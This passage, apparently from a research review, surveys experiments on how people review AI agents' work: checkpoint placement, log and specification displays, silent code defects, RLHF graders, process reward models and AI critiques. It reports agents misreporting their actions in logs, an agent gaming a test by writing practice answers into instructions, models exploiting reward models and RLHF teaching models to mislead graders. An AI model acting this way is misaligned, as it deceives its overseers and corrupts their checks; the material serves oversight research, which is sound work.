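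The best number of checks depends strongly on how reliable the agent is. In a simulated task with 16 steps, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step had a 70% chance or less of being right. At 99%, it placed a single check at the end. When checks were placed at random, the task took longer if they were very rare or very frequent.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model's stopping points with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks. These checks reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

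These savings are probably larger than most users would see. The comparison of times seems to include only runs with a mistake, and in a run without one, extra checks only add time. More fundamentally, the model assumes that the reviewer can always tell at a stop whether the work is right. When Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use real agents, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 runs. A wrong approval does extra harm under this scheme, because the reviewer then treats all the earlier steps as correct and looks for later problems in the wrong place.

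In the museum example, a model based on time would give little reason to stop at the guess, because it comes at step 4 of 6 and redoing the work after it would take almost no time. The model leaves out that the guess is easier to question at that point than in the final answer. It also leaves out the harm from an irreversible payment or deletion, though Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks before such high-stakes actions.

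Reviewers may approve an action out of routine even when the system pauses at the right point. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people supervised 18 agent actions in a simulated working day, using per-action approval, automated review or rules they had written themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

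### What forced engagement buys and costs

The best-supported benefits of making people engage with the steps are earlier correction, less rework and a better understanding of what the agent did. A user may value these even without finding more errors. The evidence that people catch more errors is weaker, and the extra work gives them new chances to make mistakes.

Those mistakes matter more as systems improve. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice on 5 claims in 100, and people reject right and wrong advice at the same rates as in the fact-checking experiment. They would catch about two of the five errors whether they saw no steps or worked through them. But they would reject about 19 pieces of right advice after working through the steps, compared with 13 if they saw none. (Real reviewers would probably reject less advice of either kind from a better system.)

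Stopping at every step therefore makes most sense when the agent often fails, when later steps depend heavily on earlier ones, or when the goal is to collect the reviewer's judgement of each step, as with graders who label steps for training. For a fairly reliable agent, it is probably better to stop only at unsupported assumptions and irreversible actions, although no experiment here compares that directly with approving every step. The museum agent would stop once, after failing to find the child price, and ask the parent to supply it.

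## Experiments on reviewing the log of an AI agent

Most agents don't ask for missing information, such as a price. They finish the task and leave a log of pages opened, buttons clicked and files written, often with screenshots and a running commentary. The model usually writes the commentary and can misreport an event as easily as it can misstate a reason, although a log seems easier to check than reasoning text because it describes events outside the model.

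### Working with the standard log

The aquarium comparison comes from the first of three studies that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran with Magentic-UI, an experimental web-browsing agent. The agent's log contains the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

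In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 searches of a recipe site for tuna appetizers, and 10 of 12 aquarium comparisons.

In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant read this and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. The participant needed to look at the cart, because the log entry was false and reading it more carefully would not have helped.

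In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible. In the aquarium task, besides guessing the youth price, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. A third participant saw that the agent was not on the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

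These failure rates measure how well people and the agent did together, not how well people review. The researchers chose tasks on which the agent sometimes made mistakes, and participants had three runs to follow. Participants could also change the plan and try again.

### Three shorter displays

The second study tested reviewing on its own. Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished runs had produced the right answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three condensed displays by hand:

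- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions, in order.
- **Cited text:** a short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots.
- **Specification:** a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the assumptions the agent had made.

The full log stayed available beside each display. The counts below follow from the reported percentages.

| Display | Wrong outputs caught | Time on wrong outputs | Right outputs accepted | Time on right outputs |
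|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 427 seconds | 11 of 12 (92%) | 320 seconds |
| Cited text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 294 seconds | 10 of 12 (83%) | 574 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 542 seconds | 12 of 12 (100%) | 492 seconds |

People caught the most errors with the specification, but they spent about nine minutes on each wrong output. They also consulted the full log more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited text). Some of the specification's advantage may therefore come from people reading more of the log.

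A more serious weakness of the comparison is that each display came with its own tasks, and only two of the three tasks per display had a wrong output. If one of the specification's two errors was easy to spot, that alone could explain the six-judgement gap between the specification and the flowchart. The researchers also decided to count "insufficient information" as a correct verdict on some tasks after seeing that it was a fair reading.

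Participants ranked the specification first overall, just ahead of the cited text, and the full log last. But the eight people who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put the full log first, because of its detail.

### How a reasonable process excused a wrong answer

Six of the 12 participants explained accepting a wrong output by saying that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and another approved of the website the agent had started from.

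The trouble with this reasoning is that a sensible process is common to right and wrong runs. A flowchart of the museum task would have boxes for opening the website, looking up prices, multiplying and comparing. It could have exactly the same boxes whether the agent found the child price or guessed it. Bayes' rule gives the effect that a piece of evidence should have on a reviewer's belief:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{right})}$$

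Suppose the parent thinks the agent has a one in five chance of being wrong, so the odds are 1 to 4. If the box "Looked up child price" appears equally often in right and wrong runs, the last fraction is 1 and the odds should stay at 1 to 4. Now suppose the display contains the line "No page listed a child price", and that this line appears in 60% of wrong runs and 5% of right ones. The last fraction is 12, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the chance of an error rises to 75%. (These numbers are invented.)

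The participants seem to have found evidence of the first kind reassuring. Some also found screenshots reassuring, and accepted a wrong answer because the display had supporting material for every criterion they could think of.

Process information was still useful when a step was missing, because a missing step changes the flowchart, while a badly executed one usually doesn't. One participant caught an error because the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, as the task required.

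### A specification linked to the log

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. The researchers compared this drill-down display with the ordinary log.

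Twelve new participants each judged two correct and two incorrect outputs with each display. They could also search the web, and had a soft limit of five minutes per output. The counts below are again calculated from the reported averages.

| Measure | Ordinary log | Log with linked specification |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Errors found | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
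| False alarms | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Time on errors found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in errors found (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence in missed errors | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence in right outputs accepted | 5.1 | 4.7 |

Participants found the same number of errors with each display. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because they raised two fewer false alarms. This matches what Tatasciore and colleagues found with unmanned vehicles.

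The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary log, people who accepted a wrong output were less confident than people who accepted a right one (3.6 compared with 5.1), so they could have caught some errors by checking again whenever they felt unsure. With the linked specification, this difference disappeared (4.8 compared with 4.7), so paying attention to their doubts would not have helped them find errors.

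The ticks may be part of the reason. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent had falsely logged it as met. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. For example, a parent could confirm that four visits at $80 cost $320 without learning anything about the $16.

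All of these results are uncertain. The 95% interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94 standard deviations, which includes both a moderate harm and a large benefit. The interval for time on errors found (−1.54 to 0.12) also includes zero. The interval for confidence in missed errors (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes zero, and it should probably be wider because the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as independent.

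The experiment may understate the value of the specification because many participants redid the task in the browser, which they could do equally well with either display. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life. But the researchers wrote the list of assumptions themselves, which may make the specification look more useful than an automatic version would be, since that would sometimes leave out the assumption that mattered.

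### Checks that a wrong answer also passes

People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they have little to read. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that wrote one short Python function at a time. Participants could read the function, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to run a set of supplied checks and were told that passing them did not guarantee correct code.

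Each person did six tasks. In two of them, the code had a silent defect, which broke a stated requirement but passed the supplied checks. Of the 72 tasks with a silent defect, 71 had usable results, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of those (39%). Participants usually did more than the minimum, so Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each review ended.

| Where the review ended | Tasks |
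|---|---|
| Ran only the supplied checks | 6 |
| Added general checks, such as repeating the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One function calculated members' charges minus their refunds, but the defective version ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

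Most of the failed reviews relied on checks that the defective code would pass as easily as correct code. Participants produced evidence that would expose the defect in 35 of the 71 tasks, and fixed the defect in 26 of those. In the other 36 tasks, they fixed only two. The paper's conclusion that participants never produced such evidence is therefore too strong. Producing the right evidence seems to be the main difficulty, although people who knew what to test were probably also better at interpreting the result.

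Participants rarely realized that their checks had been inadequate. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed a defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others.

The average catch rate depends heavily on which defects are chosen. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund defect, but only one fixed a timetable function that merged back-to-back classes into one. The exercises were also short, with little at stake, and some participants said they would check serious work more closely.

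The results suggest that reviewers can do better. After seeing how their first three solutions had performed, participants fixed 51% of silent defects in the second half of the session, up from 28% in the first. More of their checks tested something relevant, although they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

Participants were also more likely to fix a silent defect just after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed its supplied checks, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people did those 11 tasks, so this is at most a hint that suspicion fades quickly once the agent gets something right.

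### Finding a fact is easier than judging a result

A better display can make a log easier to search. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that shows an agent's reasoning, tool calls, files and timings in separate views. Eight people answered questions about finished runs using this interface and the agent's standard dashboard. Each run had 14 or 15 questions, such as which files the agent had produced and how long each part had taken.

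Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, although one person's score of 50% on the dashboard accounts for part of that gap. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI. Both interfaces contained the same kinds of information, so the differences come from how it was organised.

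These questions had answers in the log, and participants received guidance on where to look. A reviewer who has to accept or reject a result doesn't know which question to ask. In one run from the study, the agent had to improve the instructions given to a model that answers medical exam questions. It wrote the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, which it had been told not to do. The model then scored 100% on the practice questions but 42% on the test. A participant could have quickly found which files the agent wrote and how long it took without realising that the practice score was meaningless.

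Zhao and colleagues call their measure trajectory comprehension and don't present it as a test of judgement. Their result is most relevant to auditors investigating a specific complaint. In the museum case, such an auditor would want to find every page where the agent looked for a child price, and could probably find them faster with this kind of interface.

### What a list of actions leaves out

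An agent's log records only what the agent does, so it has no entry for the part of a page that the agent didn't scroll to, the official website it didn't visit, or the question about residency it didn't ask. A failed search does get an entry, but often only as one more search among many. A participant in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues described this limit, saying they could "only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong", but not whether the search was complete.

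To notice an omission, the reviewer needs something to compare the log with, such as the original request, the plan or their own knowledge of the task. A display can supply some of this information. In the second study, one participant preferred the specification because it alone showed what the agent had been unable to find. The third study's display also distinguished requirements that the agent had contradicted from those for which it had found no information.

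Diagrams can also reveal omissions, despite the flowchart's poor results. Wu and colleagues compared a chat window, showing the request, the agent's progress and the output, with the same window plus a diagram of the run. Reviewers could click on any step in the diagram to see its inputs and outputs. They judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it. The type of error mattered a great deal:

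| Error | Correct verdicts, chat only | Correct verdicts, with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| One of three required lists was missing | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent loaded old reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent treated a fictional place as being in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

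The missing list appeared in the diagram as a missing branch, and one participant reasoned that there should have been a third branch. The diagram helped least with the fictional place, because the agent had done every step in the right order but misjudged the content of one step. The museum agent's guess falls between these two cases. If the diagram drew an arrow from the ticket page to the child price only when the page contained that price, reviewers could see from the missing arrow that the agent had guessed.

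All of these runs had errors, so some of the improvement could come from reviewers being more suspicious. But greater suspicion wouldn't easily explain why the diagram helped so much more with some errors than with others. The diagram was also compared with a sparse chat window, not a full log.

*DiLLS* (2026) describes a tool for developers of multi-agent systems. The tool summarises the agents' behavior at several levels, including the plan and the actions that carried it out. In a fixed time, participants found an average of 3.67 failures with it, more than with the comparison display. Some of these failures were planned actions that the agents skipped. With the comparison display, participants often got lost in the details of individual operations after reading the plan.

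Logs often contain evidence that nobody uses, so omission is only part of the problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 72% of the failed runs it examined contained something that contradicted the error before the failure occurred. In 88% of those cases, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on it. The figures concern agents rather than human reviewers, but they suggest that a list of places where the log contradicts itself would be a useful addition to a list of assumptions.

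Reviewers may also disagree about what a log shows. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people independently read 40 agent traces and judged whether the agent had actually verified its work. Their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a line such as "Checked the total" evidently leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

### Showing assumptions

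Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues liked the lists of assumptions, and some found errors through them. A listed assumption gives people something to check and lets them apply their own standards. In the aquarium task, prices changed from day to day, and three people noticed that the price was a guess. One wanted to use an average, one a maximum and one a weekend price, so no agent could have chosen the right price for all three without asking.

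*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested Sidecar, an assistant that reads another agent's work while that agent is still running and lists decisions that the user's request left open, such as the formula for how many dishes a party needs. Before the run finished, six of the 16 participants discovered decisions they didn't want. The study didn't measure how many such decisions participants missed, or how often Sidecar failed to list one.

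The extra attention took more effort, with median mental demand rising from 2.5 to 5.0 out of 7 with Sidecar, which also suggested new ideas. What people found relevant also varied. A designer with no coding background had no use for a decision about an algorithm, but wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and fonts.

Listing an assumption also helps only if the reviewer can resolve it. *MUSE* (2026) describes a tool that warns people about doubtful steps in an agent's data analysis. The most common mistake, at 56%, was an unverified assumption about what the data meant, such as what a column contained. Participants tended to act on warnings that came with a ready fix, and more often left a warning unresolved if it required knowledge of the subject. The museum list should therefore link to the ticket page and let the parent type in the right price, so that acting on the warning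 takes seconds.

### Do drill-down displays help?

Participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for drill-down displays, which seem to avoid the choice between too much output and too little. The evidence that these displays help reviewers catch errors is mixed. Reviewers did better with *DiLLS* and with the clickable diagram that Wu and colleagues tested, but they found no more errors with the linked specification.

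Reviewers may understand a system better without checking it more. In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave eight developers an expandable map of the software that their coding agent was changing, while eight others had only chat. The groups scored about the same on a test of how the new features worked (medians of 6.0 and 5.5 out of 16), but developers with the map earned more of their points for knowing how the parts fitted together and fewer for knowing where the code was. They also trusted the agent slightly less, yet all eight admitted accepting some changes without really checking them.

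The weakness of showing details only on request is that reviewers may not open them. One participant in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues described starting from the summary and clicking further only on "signs of inaccuracy". In the spreadsheet study by Sabouri and colleagues, only 6 of the 16 participants used the feature that showed the logic behind a calculation.

A simple model shows why the overview matters so much. Let *s* be the chance that the overview contains a sign of the error. Let *a* be the chance that the reviewer opens the right detail after seeing a sign, *b* the chance that they open it anyway, and *r* the chance that they recognise the error once they are there. Then

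$$\text{errors found} = r\,[\,s\,a + (1-s)\,b\,]$$

Suppose *a* is 90%, *b* is 10% and *r* is 70%. If the overview shows signs of 30% of errors, the reviewer finds 24% of them. Clarifying the details enough to raise *r* to 90% increases this to 31%. Improving the overview instead, so that it shows signs of 80% of errors, increases it to 52%. These inputs are assumptions, but improving the overview helps more whenever people rarely open details without a reason.

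On this account, unmet requirements, failed searches and assumptions make a better top level for a drill-down display than an overview of completed steps, which looks much the same whether or not the agent did the steps properly. The linked specification had this content but didn't increase the number of errors found. Its green ticks were based on the agent's own claims, so the overview may have contained few signs of the errors that participants missed.

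None of these experiments compared a group given an overview with details to a group given the same overview alone, so it is unclear how much of any benefit comes from being able to open the details. For users with a minute or two, the overview may provide nearly all the benefit. Auditors need the details regardless, because they have to establish what the agent did and can't rely on a summary.

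## Studies of people who grade AI output for training and evaluation

A grader who doesn't notice that the agent guessed the child price may help teach it to guess. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers collect graders' verdicts, usually train a *reward model* to predict them, and then adjust the main model so that its outputs score well. The main model learns to produce whatever graders approve of, which depends on what they can see.

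Graders' random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of verdicts, which limits their harm, but mistakes caused by what the display hides don't.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. When the agent can't find a price, it can either guess or ask the user. Suppose graders approve 60% of the outputs that ask. Guesses lead to the right answer 30% of the time, and graders approve 95% of right answers. If they also approve a share *m* of wrong answers, their approval rate for guessing is

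$$0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7m$$

Guessing earns more approval than asking once *m*, the share of wrong guesses that graders miss, exceeds 45%. If graders miss 40% with one display and 50% with another, the first would train the agent to ask and the second would train it to guess.

### Grading results and grading steps

Developers can have graders judge only the final result or every step that led to it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school-level maths problems. One model was rewarded for right final answers, and another was trained to imitate complete solutions written by people. The models got about the same share of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%). But among solutions with the right final answer, 19.8% of the first model's contained a mistake along the way, compared with 11.4%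 of the second's. One solution about face masks, for example, included the line "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the right total. Graders often disagreed about these mistakes, so both figures are rough.

A grader who checks only results would approve that solution. In the museum case, if a child ticket really cost $15, the advice to buy the pass would be right, and grading by result would reward the agent for guessing.

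Step grading doesn't always require people to label the steps. Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model using only whether each final answer was right. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the labels it was trained on. When they used it to choose among solutions from the model that imitated people, the share of right answers that contained a wrong step fell to 4.4%, compared with 3.5% for a reward model trained on human step labels. They warn that maths may be unusual, because a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

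They also make a longer-term argument for grading steps. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could learn to steer people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If graders rate each action separately, the assistant gains nothing from influencing later ratings. The experiment did not test this, and the argument depends on graders understanding each action well enough to judge it.

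### Stopping at the first wrong step

To collect step labels, Uesato and colleagues showed graders the problem, the correct solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the step containing it and all later ones as incorrect. Graders made one decision per solution, which produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

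In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released a far larger dataset called PRM800K, with 800,000 labels for steps in solutions to harder maths problems. Labellers rated each step as right, wrong or neutral (not wrong, but making no progress). In the second phase, they stopped at the first error. A model trained with step labels solved 78% of a sample of test problems.

In one example from the dataset, a model had to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. Its solution had 16 steps, and the third gave the wrong prime factors for 200,000. The labeller rated three steps and four alternatives to the faulty one, but not the other 13 steps.

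The rule saves much less reading as models improve. If each step has a chance *p* of being wrong when everything before it is right, a grader who makes no mistakes reads on average

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

steps of an *n*-step trace. For 20 steps, that is about 9 steps when *p* is 10%, but 18 steps when *p* is 1%.

Stopping early also makes a false alarm more damaging. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, as in the 20-step model, and the real error is at step 15, the grader has a 25% chance of stopping too soon. The grader then never reaches the real error, and all the sound steps between the false alarm and that error get the wrong label.

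Graders usually agree on where an error is when they know there is one. When Uesato and colleagues had two people label the same training solutions, the two labelers chose the same first mistake 92% of the time. The researchers had picked the problems because the model usually got them wrong, and had removed graders who often disagreed with others. Graders also had the correct solution to compare against, which a reviewer of an agent usually lacks.

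Agreement was much weaker when the final answer was right and graders had to decide whether all the steps were sound. They gave the same verdict 87% of the time, but in most of those cases both accepted the trace. Judging from the reported figures, when one grader found a mistake, a second grader also found one only about 40% of the time. Step grading should be most useful in these cases, since grading by result would miss the mistake.

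Researchers still use the rule. In *AutoPRM* (2024), for example, human annotators mark the first significant error, and all later steps count as incorrect. The annotation tool Potato also applies the rule by default when people label agent logs, according to its *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*. The rule suits agents poorly because they often recover from mistakes. If the museum agent opened the wrong museum's website, noticed and went back, its recovery would count as incorrect too. Under the criteria in *VersaPRM* (2025), a step that corrects an earlier mistake can count as good.

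### Automatic step labels

Having people label each step is expensive, and their labels are less reliable on harder problems. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that human graders may penalise valid reasoning because it is too complex for them to follow. Many newer methods produce the labels automatically.

A common way to label steps automatically is to have a model finish the solution many times from a given step. The step is labeled good if most attempts reach the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes how this can mark a bad step as good if the model later corrects itself, or a good step as bad if a later step fails. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatic labels can be worse than those from people or from a language model acting as judge, although filtering the automatic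 labels for consensus can improve them.

The method in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a language model's estimates of where the first error is likely to be, and needs no human step labels or known answers. It located the first error with accuracy up to 15 percentage points higher than a language model acting as judge. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing such checkers, contains 3,400 test cases with step-by-step solutions to maths problems, mostly at competition level.

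Step checking has also spread beyond maths. *BioPRM* (2026) checks each step of a biological protocol and judges the whole protocol separately. *PRO-Step* (2026) checks whether each step taken by a system that searches for information is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it. A checker like this could catch the museum agent's guess of $16 for a child ticket, because none of the pages the agent opened gives that price.

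*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that, for agents in general, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct. It proposes using a program to run fixed checks instead of relying on a trained checker, which can have flaws. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly against step-level reward models can exploit flaws in those reward models to raise their scores without reasoning any better. People therefore still need to inspect some traces, if only to find out where the checker fails.

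### Which parts of an AI fact-check help graders?

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed comparison of displays for graders. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, they had people judge whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already labelled all 1,918 sentences. The researchers recruited participants through the website Prolific and did not select them for fact-checking skill.

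An AI checker produced the help that graders saw. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, extracted exact quotes, explained what they showed, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. Jain and colleagues ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the level of agreement among runs as its confidence. The checker judged 87.7% of sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for people without help.

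The main comparison covers 280 sentences for which the checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The checker was right about only 60.5% of them. Jain and colleagues divided graders into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, one saw only search results, and one saw search results with the selected quotes. Six groups saw various combinations of evidence with reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw a "debate", which consisted of two full outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

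The table compares three of the displays. Its last column gives sensitivity (*d′*), calculated by counting each disagreement with the checker's verdict as a reported error. The 45% and the *d′* values are approximate because they are derived from the other figures.

| What graders saw | Accuracy | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67% | 71% | 61% | 0.9 |
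| Search results and quotes | 73% | 79% | 64% | 1.2 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 70% | 86% | 45% | 1.0 |

People who saw the quotes without the checker's conclusions got better at telling when the checker was wrong. Adding its reasoning and verdicts mostly made people agree with it, which helped when it was right and did a lot of harm when it was wrong. Irons and colleagues found a similar contrast between showing people paragraphs from a source and showing them an AI's argument.

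Graders were 68.7% accurate with search results alone and 64.9% accurate with the debate, neither of which differed significantly from their accuracy with no help. The debate had about twice as much text as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues suggest that graders may have given up on it because of information overload.

### Does evidence alone lead to better-placed trust?

Jain and colleagues found stronger support for the harm from showing graders a checker's reasoning and verdicts than for the benefit of showing them evidence alone. The fall in accuracy when the checker was wrong was large and highly significant. It persisted even when graders could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, by contrast, a larger bonus reduced overreliance.

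The benefit of evidence alone is much less certain. Its difference from no help had a *p*-value of 0.023, but Jain and colleagues compared nine displays against no help. If none of the displays had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one *p*-value this low. Evidence alone did significantly better than the debate and verdicts with confidence scores, but it did not do significantly better than any other display, including search results alone.

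Graders also spent much longer on each sentence when they saw the evidence, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time. Time can't explain all of it, though, because people who saw only search results took the longest and were hardly more accurate than people without help.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference in a later round with more experienced graders from the same pool. Graders without help judged 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences correctly, slightly more than the earlier group with evidence. Showing the full output, including verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

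Practice may also explain much of the paper's main result. Jain and colleagues used the checker's verdicts on cases where its confidence was high and majority votes from people on the rest. Accuracy was 89.3% when those people worked unassisted and 91.3% when they saw evidence. But the votes with evidence came later, from a pool that included people who had already done the task. When the researchers compared equally practised groups, accuracy was 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it.

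A developer can be fairly confident in hiding the checker's verdict from graders who handle its uncertain cases. Showing the quotes seems to help inexperienced graders, but may only cost time once they know the task. (The experiments don't show what would help specialists.)

### What happens when graders see possible answers?

Two follow-ups tested displays that give graders answers instead of evidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 lay graders and showed some of them GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 questions the AI was unsure about, graders' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the AI's accuracy alone (37.7%). The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the AI's top answer was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically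 significant.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. In the study, 416 graders judged 3,957 items, answering questions such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether an AI was being deceptive. Some graders saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, with reasons. To discourage automatic agreement, the answers were shown in random order and without the model's confidence.

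Majority votes were 61.7% accurate with this help and 62.5% accurate without it. But with the help, accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and from 89.7% to 81.2% on detailed plans that were unsafe. When the top-ranked candidate was wrong, graders seldom chose the right one, even though they couldn't see the ranking. In a set of items about lying, they chose the right one only 11% of the time.

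These comparisons are observational, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the display. The candidates also came from a version of Sonnet without web search, while the version used for comparison could search on some tasks. This may partly explain why accuracy on one fact-checking dataset fell by 26.3 points.

With a better model, overall accuracy could completely hide this problem. If the model answered 95% of items correctly and graders' accuracy on its right and wrong answers stayed the same, showing candidate answers would raise graders' overall accuracy from about 74% to 80%, but they would correct only 21% of the model's errors instead of 37%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose the display that lets more errors into the training data.

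Both studies also tested splitting items into smaller questions and giving people the parts the AI was unsure about. Xu and colleagues found that this helped with questions about long texts but not with detecting deception. In a conversation about gardening, for instance, the AI produced questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the other AI was behaving suspiciously. In one dataset used by Shi and colleagues, the AI had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, so graders mostly reviewed its answers.

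Neither study tested evidence without answers, so it is unknown whether the benefit Jain and colleagues found extends to agents' plans or to deception. Shi and colleagues still recommend evidence as a promising starting point.

### Critiques

A *critique* is a short text that points out a flaw in an output. For the museum answer, it might be "No page lists a child price, so $16 is a guess." Much like the pointer in the 20-step model, a critique directs the grader to one place instead of showing everything.

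*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) found that labellers who saw AI critiques reported more flaws in about the same time. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but the number of serious flaws they reported also rose. They also rated the answers lower, which could mean that they found real errors or that they became harsher.

Labellers edited only 15.3% of the AI critiques they used. The critiques may have been good, or labellers may have accepted them without much thought. The critic had also learned from the same pool of labellers, so it may have been especially good at making points they would accept.

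In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained critic models to find mistakes in code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and people preferred the critics' comments to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that graders had rated "flawless". However, they sometimes invented bugs. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

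That contribution becomes more important as errors get rarer. Suppose a critic reports a real flaw in 80% of faulty outputs and a nonexistent one in 20% of sound outputs. If half of all outputs are faulty, 80% of the flaws it reports are real. If only 5% are faulty, the share falls to 17%. Graders could then reject many good outputs, or get used to ignoring the critic and miss the real flaws.

The newest automatic step checkers could serve as critics, since they locate errors. But *ProcessBench* and similar tests measure only whether a checker finds the error by itself, not whether seeing its critique helps a grader make a better decision. The experiments with verdicts and candidate answers suggest that the critique may not help.

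### Training for approval and training for checkable text

When training rewards graders' approval, a model can learn what persuades them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with question answering and programming. Training with imperfect rewards made models better at convincing people who had limited time to check, but not more correct.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the question-answering task, training had not improved the explanations, so people often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure". Approval was therefore an unreliable measure of correctness, since people accepted persuasive wrong answers and doubted right answers with poor explanations.

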